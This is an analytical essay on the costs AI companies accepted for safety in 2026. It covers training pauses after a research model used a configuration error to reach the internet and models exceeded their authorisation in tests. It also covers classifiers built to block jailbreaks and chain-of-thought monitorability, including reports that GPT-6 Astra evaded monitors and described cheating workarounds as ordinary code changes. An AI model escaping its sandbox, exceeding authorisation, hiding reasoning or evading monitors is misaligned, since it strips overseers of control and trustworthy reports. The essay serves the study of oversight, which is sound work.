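Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her view that companies should take enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than wait for a fixed period. OpenAI's hold on its largest run partly fits this approach, since it ended when the new requirements were in place. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them, and several of its senior safety staff had recently left.

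### A second pause

Three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

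Accounts differ on what caused the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to earlier incidents involving US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, adds that OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing those incidents. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the escape to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the announcement. That makes the escape the more likely trigger. The publicity may have affected how much OpenAI said about the pause.

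OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that further safeguards were in place. During the pause, it had AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had separately found weaknesses during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

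In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorisation in internal tests. Two weeks earlier, according to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Both companies may also have had commercial reasons, since customers don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

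### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, that it was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect the model from theft, and that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

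He called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Plan C, a six-week delay would use up about 70% of a two-month lead or 15% of a nine-month one. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress would have taken Anthropic twelve weeks in 2025.

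UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay. But Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These transfers could slow the company for longer than six weeks.

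Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research. In the earlier example, an imaginary company lost about 3.6% of its research progress to a similar wait, but Anthropic could lose more or less.

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, in a document it filed in October before selling shares to the public. False statements in such a document carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the company did postpone something. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on 9 November.

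Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing. Investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and some funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a stock index.

### Larger budgets or visible failures

The table lists the main costs of 2026 for which the companies gave some account of timing.

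| Company and period | What it held up | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | About four months | Not clear |
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Faults found in training |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new features, and the usual work of about 150 engineers | Two or three months | Growing exposure to attack |
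| OpenAI, July and August | Training of its latest models | Two weeks, and perhaps six for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic, August | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised access during tests |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development and its release | Unknown | Signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's escape to the internet |
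| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A stricter internal standard |

The information about each company's costs comes mainly from the company itself. All of these measures would go beyond what ten employees could impose, because they delayed training or releases or took up other teams' time. Apart from the Mythos delay, the delays were also shorter than most of those Greenblatt had in mind for Plan C. None of the companies claimed to have a high-assurance safety case before it resumed, which fits his expectation that companies would carry on without one.

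OpenAI's record suggests that it makes sacrifices for safety mainly after a visible failure. Both of its training pauses followed one, although it slowed Astra because of test results. Anthropic's record is more mixed, since no public failure preceded its work in April or its delay in November. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that it sometimes accepts a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. By November, politicians and technology experts were also pressing AI companies to slow down, so outside pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's delay.

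After a failure, a company may accept a larger slowdown for safety even if it cares no more about safety than before, because the failure is evidence about its own AI. In the earlier example, a developer would accept a slowdown of up to 8% for a technique that cut the risk from its own AI from 10% to 8%. If an incident convinces the developer that the risk is really 20%, and that the technique would cut it to 16%, the largest slowdown it would accept doubles to 16%. At that slowdown, inaction risk rises from 20% to 20/0.84 = 23.8%, so the chance of avoiding any catastrophe is 0.84 × 0.762 = 64%, the same as without the technique (0.80 × 0.80).

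If the companies had learned in this way, they would keep accepting these costs after the publicity faded, and they would look for dangers they hadn't yet seen. OpenAI's monitoring is some evidence of this, since it uses compute every day and now covers previously unmonitored work. However, both companies made many of their largest changes where something had just gone wrong. Anthropic's security work in the spring had mostly not covered tests run by outside partners, and the company gave those partners stricter rules only after its models had broken out of bounds in those tests. Tying budgets to visible failures would be a particular problem for techniques against scheming, because a scheming model would try to avoid such failures.

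The timing of the summer's pauses may also have limited how much ground each company lost. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training at around the same time, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by slowing alone. The November delay is a harder test of what a company will accept, because Anthropic chose it without any sign that OpenAI would stop training too. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension would further reduce the company's lead, which it would now have to justify to public shareholders.

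## Classifiers that block dangerous requests: cutting the cost of a working safeguard

A filter that blocks dangerous requests adds a little to the cost of every answer for as long as the company sells answers, whereas a pause in training delays the company by days or weeks at a time. Anthropic has published what its filter cost in early 2025 and a year later, after its researchers had worked to reduce that cost.

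The filter consists of classifiers, AI models that judge whether a piece of text belongs to some category, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic already trains its chatbot, Claude, to refuse requests for such help, but people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safety training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. With one, somebody without expertise could get help with every step of making a weapon.

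### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has two parts. An input classifier reads the user's message. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore read a reply as it is written, without waiting for a check on the finished text.

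Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's post about the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives an example in which the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many requests and answers for each category, and software varies them, for instance by translating or rewording them. The team trains the classifiers on these examples and on harmless text from contractors. Without the rules about what to allow, the classifiers block too much. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

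In a competition with rewards of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype was too strict for commercial use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Sharma and colleagues then wrote more rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training examples more. With the improved method, a filter for all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic.

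The best-known figures come from a narrower filter that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and inference compute by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a week-long public trial, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a filter of this kind. It held for five days before one team found a universal jailbreak.

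The classifiers used a lot of compute because they were themselves language models. They were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they had to read everything a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read and wrote. The extra 23.7% is more than twice the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

### Reading the reply together with the question

A reply can look harmless by itself but harmful beside the question it answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the reply in the context of the conversation.

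The researchers compared the new design with their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design. Testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers counted a serious weakness whenever one method of attack worked on more than five of the questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, which is less than half the rate.

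Anthropic's exchange classifier was safer than the earlier filter, which was already expensive, but it cost about 50% more to run because it used a Haiku-sized model to read the replies instead of a smaller one.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Very few conversations involve weapons, so a company that runs a compute-intensive classifier on all of them wastes most of the compute. In a two-stage design, a classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more intensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. OpenAI uses a related design, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology.

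Some invented numbers show where the saving comes from. Suppose a company handles a million harmless exchanges and 100 dangerous ones a day, and answering each exchange takes 100 units of compute. The company has two classifiers. The first uses 20 units per exchange, catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless ones. The second uses 2 units and flags 98% of dangerous exchanges, but it also flags 5% of harmless ones. If the company refused everything the second classifier flagged, it would refuse 50,000 harmless exchanges a day.

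With both stages, the average cost per exchange is

first-stage cost + (share passed on × second-stage cost) = 2 + (0.05 × 20) = 3 units

The overhead falls from 20% to 3%. False refusals also fall, because the company now refuses a request only if both classifiers flag it. If the cheap classifier clears half of the harmless exchanges that the expensive one would have refused, false refusals drop from 1,000 a day to 500, or 0.05%. Protection gets slightly worse. If the expensive classifier still catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it, the system stops 0.98 × 0.95 = 93% of them, so about two more get through each day.

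The company can recover that protection by using a better classifier in the second stage. That stage now checks so few exchanges that doubling its cost to 40 units adds only one unit to the average. If the better classifier catches 98% of the dangerous exchanges it checks, the system stops 96% of all dangerous exchanges at an average cost of 4 units. The system then costs less than the original classifier and stops more dangerous exchanges. In Shlegeris's terms, this pushes out the safety-usefulness frontier.

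Even at a 0.05% false refusal rate, the company in the example refuses 500 harmless requests a day to stop about 93 dangerous ones, so someone who gets a refusal has most likely done nothing wrong.

The first stage also limits how safe the system can be, because requests that it clears never reach the second stage. If attackers learned to get half of their requests past the first classifier, the system would stop at most half of them, however good the second classifier was.

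In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software would have cut the cost threefold by themselves, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the two-stage design.

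Testers found serious weaknesses at about the same rate as in the exchange classifier. No one in the competition found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Reusing the model's own computations

The first stage took about 77% of the compute in that system, so the researchers looked for a way to reduce compute further. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score, in this case for how harmful the exchange looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. The researchers estimate that a probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of even a small separate classifier.

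Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had tried this the year before in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looking for a cheaper replacement for a filter that added about 25% to inference costs. They retrained a copy of the main model's last layer to detect requests about biological weapons, with all the earlier layers shared with the main model. The retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that cost a quarter as much to run as the main model. A simple probe did about as well as a separate classifier that cost 2% as much as the main model.

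The retrained layer used perhaps 4% as much compute as the main model, though that figure is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. The tests also left a large gap, because their attacks had been aimed at other classifiers and nobody had tried to defeat the new ones directly. A probe might have turned out much easier to fool once attackers started working on it.

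Before using a probe in a real product, the researchers also had to prevent false alarms. A probe that scores text token by token may cut off a harmless answer because of one odd word, so they averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. They also had labels only for whole exchanges, although many harmful exchanges begin innocently. They therefore put most of the training weight on the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it wasn't penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score.

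In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines both scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because a probe and a classifier tend to miss different attacks. The researchers checked this by running both on the same attempted jailbreaks.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

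### What the published figures compare

Cunningham and colleagues report these results for the four systems:

| System | Compute, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
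| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's abstract says the final system uses 40 times less compute, but this is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, the final system uses about 29 times less (100/3.5). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less compute to run.

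The fall in refusals is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different traffic and measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals, about 19 conversations, when a filter for chemical weapons checked 5,000 conversations with an older model. Anthropic said at the time that this rise was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that a broader filter flagged in December 2025, while it ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those requests presumably deserved a refusal.

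The table offers a closer comparison, with a drop from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. Even these figures come from separate periods of traffic, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Refusals have clearly fallen far since the prototype, but probably mostly because of better rules, training and thresholds, and little because of the two stages or the probe.

The rates also overstate the evidence that the final system is the hardest to break, because testers found only one weakness in it. At the old design's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The researchers had also changed some of the questions and rewards before testing the final system. It is safer to conclude that the filter became far cheaper without becoming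 noticeably weaker.

At about 1% of inference compute, the filter would pass the compute part of the working test of "cheap", but it would probably fail the staffing part. Anthropic runs repeated competitions to find weaknesses, and according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it doubled the number of people working on safeguards against hacking in the month before it released Fable 5.

### What users lose to false alarms

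Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for several dangerous subjects, including biology and hacking. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually passes it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5 and hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, and that the user is notified. After a false alarm, the user therefore still gets an answer, and for an easy question it may be almost as good as Fable 5's.

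The conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers read files, search results and saved memories as well, so text the user never typed can set them off. Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, including those about biology, to discourage coordinated attacks. Companies that build products on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves, or their customers get no answer when a request is blocked.

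Because false alarms had milder consequences, Anthropic could block far more requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately released the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a performance tax on biology to avoid a time-to-deployment tax on every subject.

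NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected users' complaints about blocked questions on caterpillars, mitochondria and cancer research. Some people warned that they would cancel their subscriptions. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an early figure from Anthropic that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but nobody outside the company has verified it. Even with an average that low, a small group of users can face fallbacks far more often. If one session in 50 were about biology and every one of those fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the total. The 5% figure also can't be compared with the 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

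In August Anthropic wrote more detailed rules for biology, with expert advice, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Most people with questions about symptoms or homework should now get an answer from Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar limits on the newer Opus 5.5, and a programme that gives verified life science organisations access to the company's most capable models.

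More precise rules may not help much with the requests that remain. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request that the biology classifiers flagged in May. The user, who was affiliated with a military research institute, wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Vaccine research and weapons development often use the same methods, so a classifier can't always distinguish them based on the text alone. Checking who the user is may work better, though it puts the burden of proof on legitimate researchers.

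A gap in a filter can also lead a company to withdraw a model, as happened to Anthropic with Fable 5. Three days after its release, the US government restricted foreign access to it after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its hacking safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July, nearly three weeks later. Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed nothing beyond what weaker models could do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding more often. Such an episode gives a company a strong commercial reason to tolerate false alarms.

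Hiding a safeguard from users doesn't remove its drawbacks either. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards on requests about building advanced language models, and users couldn't see when these took effect. After criticism from AI researchers, including some who work on safety, Anthropic made the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), warning that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers.

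False alarms matter less to users if the classifier doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after replying and flags suspicious ones for later review. On Fable 5, it finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the refusal rate of the 2026 filter, and would be hard to accept if each flag blocked an answer. Instead, whoever reviews the flags would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations. Any harmful answer they found would already have reached the user.

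## Keeping a model's reasoning readable: the monitorability tax

A reasoning model's chain of thought, like the activations that Anthropic's probes reuse, already exists when a developer wants to check it. The model writes out its reasoning because this improves its answers, and a second model can read that text for signs of cheating or sabotage. The developer pays only to run the second model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Shlegeris and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety.

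Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that developers got the opportunity to read models' reasoning largely by luck. Current language models can do only a limited amount of computation before they write each token, so on a hard problem they have to write down intermediate steps and build on them. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, adds that models have struggled to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. Both facts could change, and a developer that wants informative reasoning may have to turn down some training methods, designs and product features.

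### What a developer gives up

In reinforcement learning, a grader decides which behaviour to reward. If the grader could read the chain of thought, it could penalise any plan to cheat. But Korbak cites work by a colleague, Bowen Baker, suggesting that using a chain-of-thought monitor to set rewards makes the reasoning less monitorable. The model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. A developer that keeps the reasoning away from graders therefore gives up feedback that might improve the model's behaviour, but has a better chance of finding out how the model really behaves.

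OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on the chain of thought, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This takes continual care because graders are often language models that read transcripts, and someone has to make sure those transcripts leave out the reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability. Anthropic found the same kind of mistake before its month-long freeze on new training environments. The checks that prevent such mistakes add compliance work for everyone who builds environments or graders.

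The rule also affects products. ChatGPT shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so customers cannot check every step. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* transcribes part of a public question-and-answer session in which OpenAI explained that fully visible reasoning would become part of the product and would then be very hard to leave unsupervised. For example, if customers complained about rude or rambling reasoning, the company would want to train the model to tidy it up.

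The largest sacrifice a company makes to keep a model's reasoning readable may be giving up a more efficient design. A model with recurrent depth can run its internal calculations through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) explains that this can reduce the computing power each prompt needs, but that some of the reasoning never appears in ordinary language. If the design would cut inference costs by a third, a company that refused it would pay 50% more per answer than a rival that used it.

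Refusing the design would be easier for a company if its rivals refused it too, and they are more likely to do so if everyone can check who has. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to estimate how much step-by-step thinking a design lets a model do without writing any of it down. Redwood has proposed that companies disclose how much of this hidden reasoning their designs permit.

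### Measuring what the reasoning reveals

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the results, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on how much the model's reasoning reveals and how well the monitor understands that reasoning.

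The evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
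- Outcome-property tests look for something that the testers can check in the result, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor has to predict whether it happened.

The study combines the monitor's two kinds of success into one score, called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, gives it as a simple product:

g-mean² = share of true cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

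A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Even the monitor that scores 0.72 raises 100 false alarms for every 1,000 honest tasks, which would overwhelm a small team of reviewers.

The reasoning doesn't have to record everything that happens inside the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model doing a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work.

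In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Giving the monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the reasoning. Most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. OpenAI found very low monitorability on one test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is trying to please the user.

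Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI warned that it had followed only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect. An average over many tests can also hide a decline on tasks a model can do with little written reasoning.

### Buying more reasoning with a smaller model

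A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen where a monitor can't read it. To see how much this matters, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then used reinforcement learning to train each one on the same maths, science and coding problems. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their monitorability at equal capability.

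It found that a developer planning to run a large model at low effort could instead run a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model could be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more inference compute. OpenAI calls this cost the monitorability tax. Here is an invented example:

| | Compute per token | Tokens written | Compute per answer | Tasks solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
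| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 63% | 0.55 |
| Small model, much longer reasoning | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 60% | 0.70 |

To keep solving 60% of tasks with the small model, the company has to double its compute to 20,000 units per answer, which Leike would call a tax of 100%. If it already planned to spend that much, choosing the small model over the large one lowers the share of tasks it solves from 63% to 60%. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lost capability. The tax therefore looks larger to a company trying to cut its compute bill than to one that already planned to buy more reasoning.

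If the monitor makes both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.50 means it catches about 71% of misbehaviour, and a score of 0.70 means it catches about 84%. Moving from the lower score to the higher one cuts the share it misses by more than two fifths, from 29% to 16%. As with the other taxes Leike considered, a company might accept this one for its own research but not on every answer it sells.

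The monitor also has ten times as much to read. If it uses one unit of compute per token, the total is 11,000 units for the large model with brief reasoning and 30,000 for the small model, which raises the tax from 100% to about 170%. Users may also wait longer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. Even if the small model wrote each token three times as fast as the large one, it would take more than three times as long to write ten times as many.

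Switching also works only where a smaller model can do the job. Smaller models may not match the large model on the hardest tasks it can do, however long they reason, and companies often want their largest model for those tasks. The size of the tax is also uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model deviated noticeably from the trend in monitorability. It measured capability on subjects close to those in the training, so the tradeoff may differ on other subjects.

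A developer may be able to get more reasoning to monitor without changing models. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The monitor could then read the reasoning behind each reply. This generally improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly, and it helped more than reading the replies alone. The results are preliminary, but the method suits a small safety budget because the developer can ask the questions only about work that already looks suspicious or is especially important.

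### The decline with Astra

OpenAI ran the tests again on GPT-6 Astra and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, mainly because Astra's reasoning was often shorter and sometimes empty or nearly so. It often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The difference was especially large when both models ran at medium effort.

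When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer, and on several tests it largely closed. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on a test of whether a patient's opinion would sway the answer to a health question. In these cases the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that change. On programming tasks designed to be impossible without cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't think this necessarily shows deliberate concealment.

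Astra also relies less on written reasoning than its predecessors. When OpenAI prevented the models from reasoning in writing, Astra could do many more tasks than the earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off.

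Many people suspected that the model's design had made its reasoning harder to monitor. Two days before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in developing Astra. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes Greenblatt's view that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that the company had used the technique. Korbak said monitorability had fallen because the model was more intelligent, not because its architecture had changed.

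The system card also reports that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is "fairly confident" that no significant grading of the chain of thought was directly responsible, and quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check either judgement. If both are right, the reasoning became less informative even though OpenAI accepted the inconvenience of keeping its graders away from it. That precaution may still have prevented a worse decline.

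Without seeing the reasoning, a monitor could judge Astra's actions more easily than Sol's, but this is only partly good news. On two tests, Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. On another, in which a model secretly sent out confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid the figures less skilfully. A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

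OpenAI released Astra partly because its other tests suggested that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security limits. It found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but mostly when testers told it to try, so those results show that Astra can evade monitoring more than that it tends to. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, argues that weaker monitoring undermines some of the evidence that Astra is well aligned, though not the evidence based only on its behaviour. A company that trusts a model because its reasoning looks harmless needs to know how often harmful reasoning would go undetected.

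### Whether the tests are reliable

The tests have already produced one false alarm. Suppose that in an intervention test, a model picks answer C in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 80% with one. At least (80 − 20)/80 = 75% of its C answers in the hinted attempts are due to the hint, although nobody can tell which ones. The monitor gets the maximum detection score if it flags at least 75% of those answers. If the hint has no effect, there is no influence to detect, but chance will still make the hint appear to work on about half of all questions.

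OpenAI's original method kept every question on which the hint appeared to have any effect. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped responding to the hint by then, so there was usually no effect for the monitor to detect. They now run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They use 18 runs from each set to decide whether the hint has a clear effect and the other 12 to score the monitor, so a chance result can't both select a question and improve its score. With this correction, too few questions remained late in training for OpenAI to report any result.

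The correction makes the scores less noisy but harder to compare. A hint that changes one model's answer may not change another's, so each model's score can be based on a different set of questions. Researchers also use different cutoffs. OpenAI doesn't report an intervention test if fewer than 10% of its questions show an effect, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses a 5% cutoff.

Mistakes by graders and monitors can also change the scores. In one of the Astra tests, most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader about what counted as permission, and one of Sol's lower scores depended on just two missed cases. In the impossible programming tasks, if a model finds an honest solution that the designers overlooked, the grader may record it as cheating that the monitor missed.

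Many of the tests also don't closely resemble the danger that worries safety researchers. A model that reveals how a hint affected its answer may not reveal sabotage as readily. The outcome-property tests are closer to that danger, but OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. As models misbehave less in tests, monitors will also have fewer examples to catch.

Other developers have nevertheless started to use the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because the latter shows its full chain of thought. The two did equally well on the process tests. Outsiders can't make the same comparison when a developer shows only summaries of a model's chain of thought, so they have to rely on the developer's own figures.

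These flaws make the size of Astra's decline uncertain, but the decline itself is probably real. When OpenAI used the corrected method and ran both models at medium effort, Astra scored lower on almost all the tests. Astra can also do more without written reasoning, which is separate evidence that doesn't depend on any monitor's judgement. OpenAI also had little to gain from announcing that its new flagship was harder to oversee.

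### Does the protection last?

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sets two conditions for relying on this safeguard. The developer must show that its model can't do anything dangerous without a chain of thought, and that a monitor can detect any danger that the chain of thought makes possible. Astra's results weaken the case for the first condition, because Astra can do much more without writing anything down. They are more encouraging on the second, because longer reasoning usually still contained what the monitor needed. Monitoring therefore protects best against harm that takes a lot of reasoning to carry out, but better models need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

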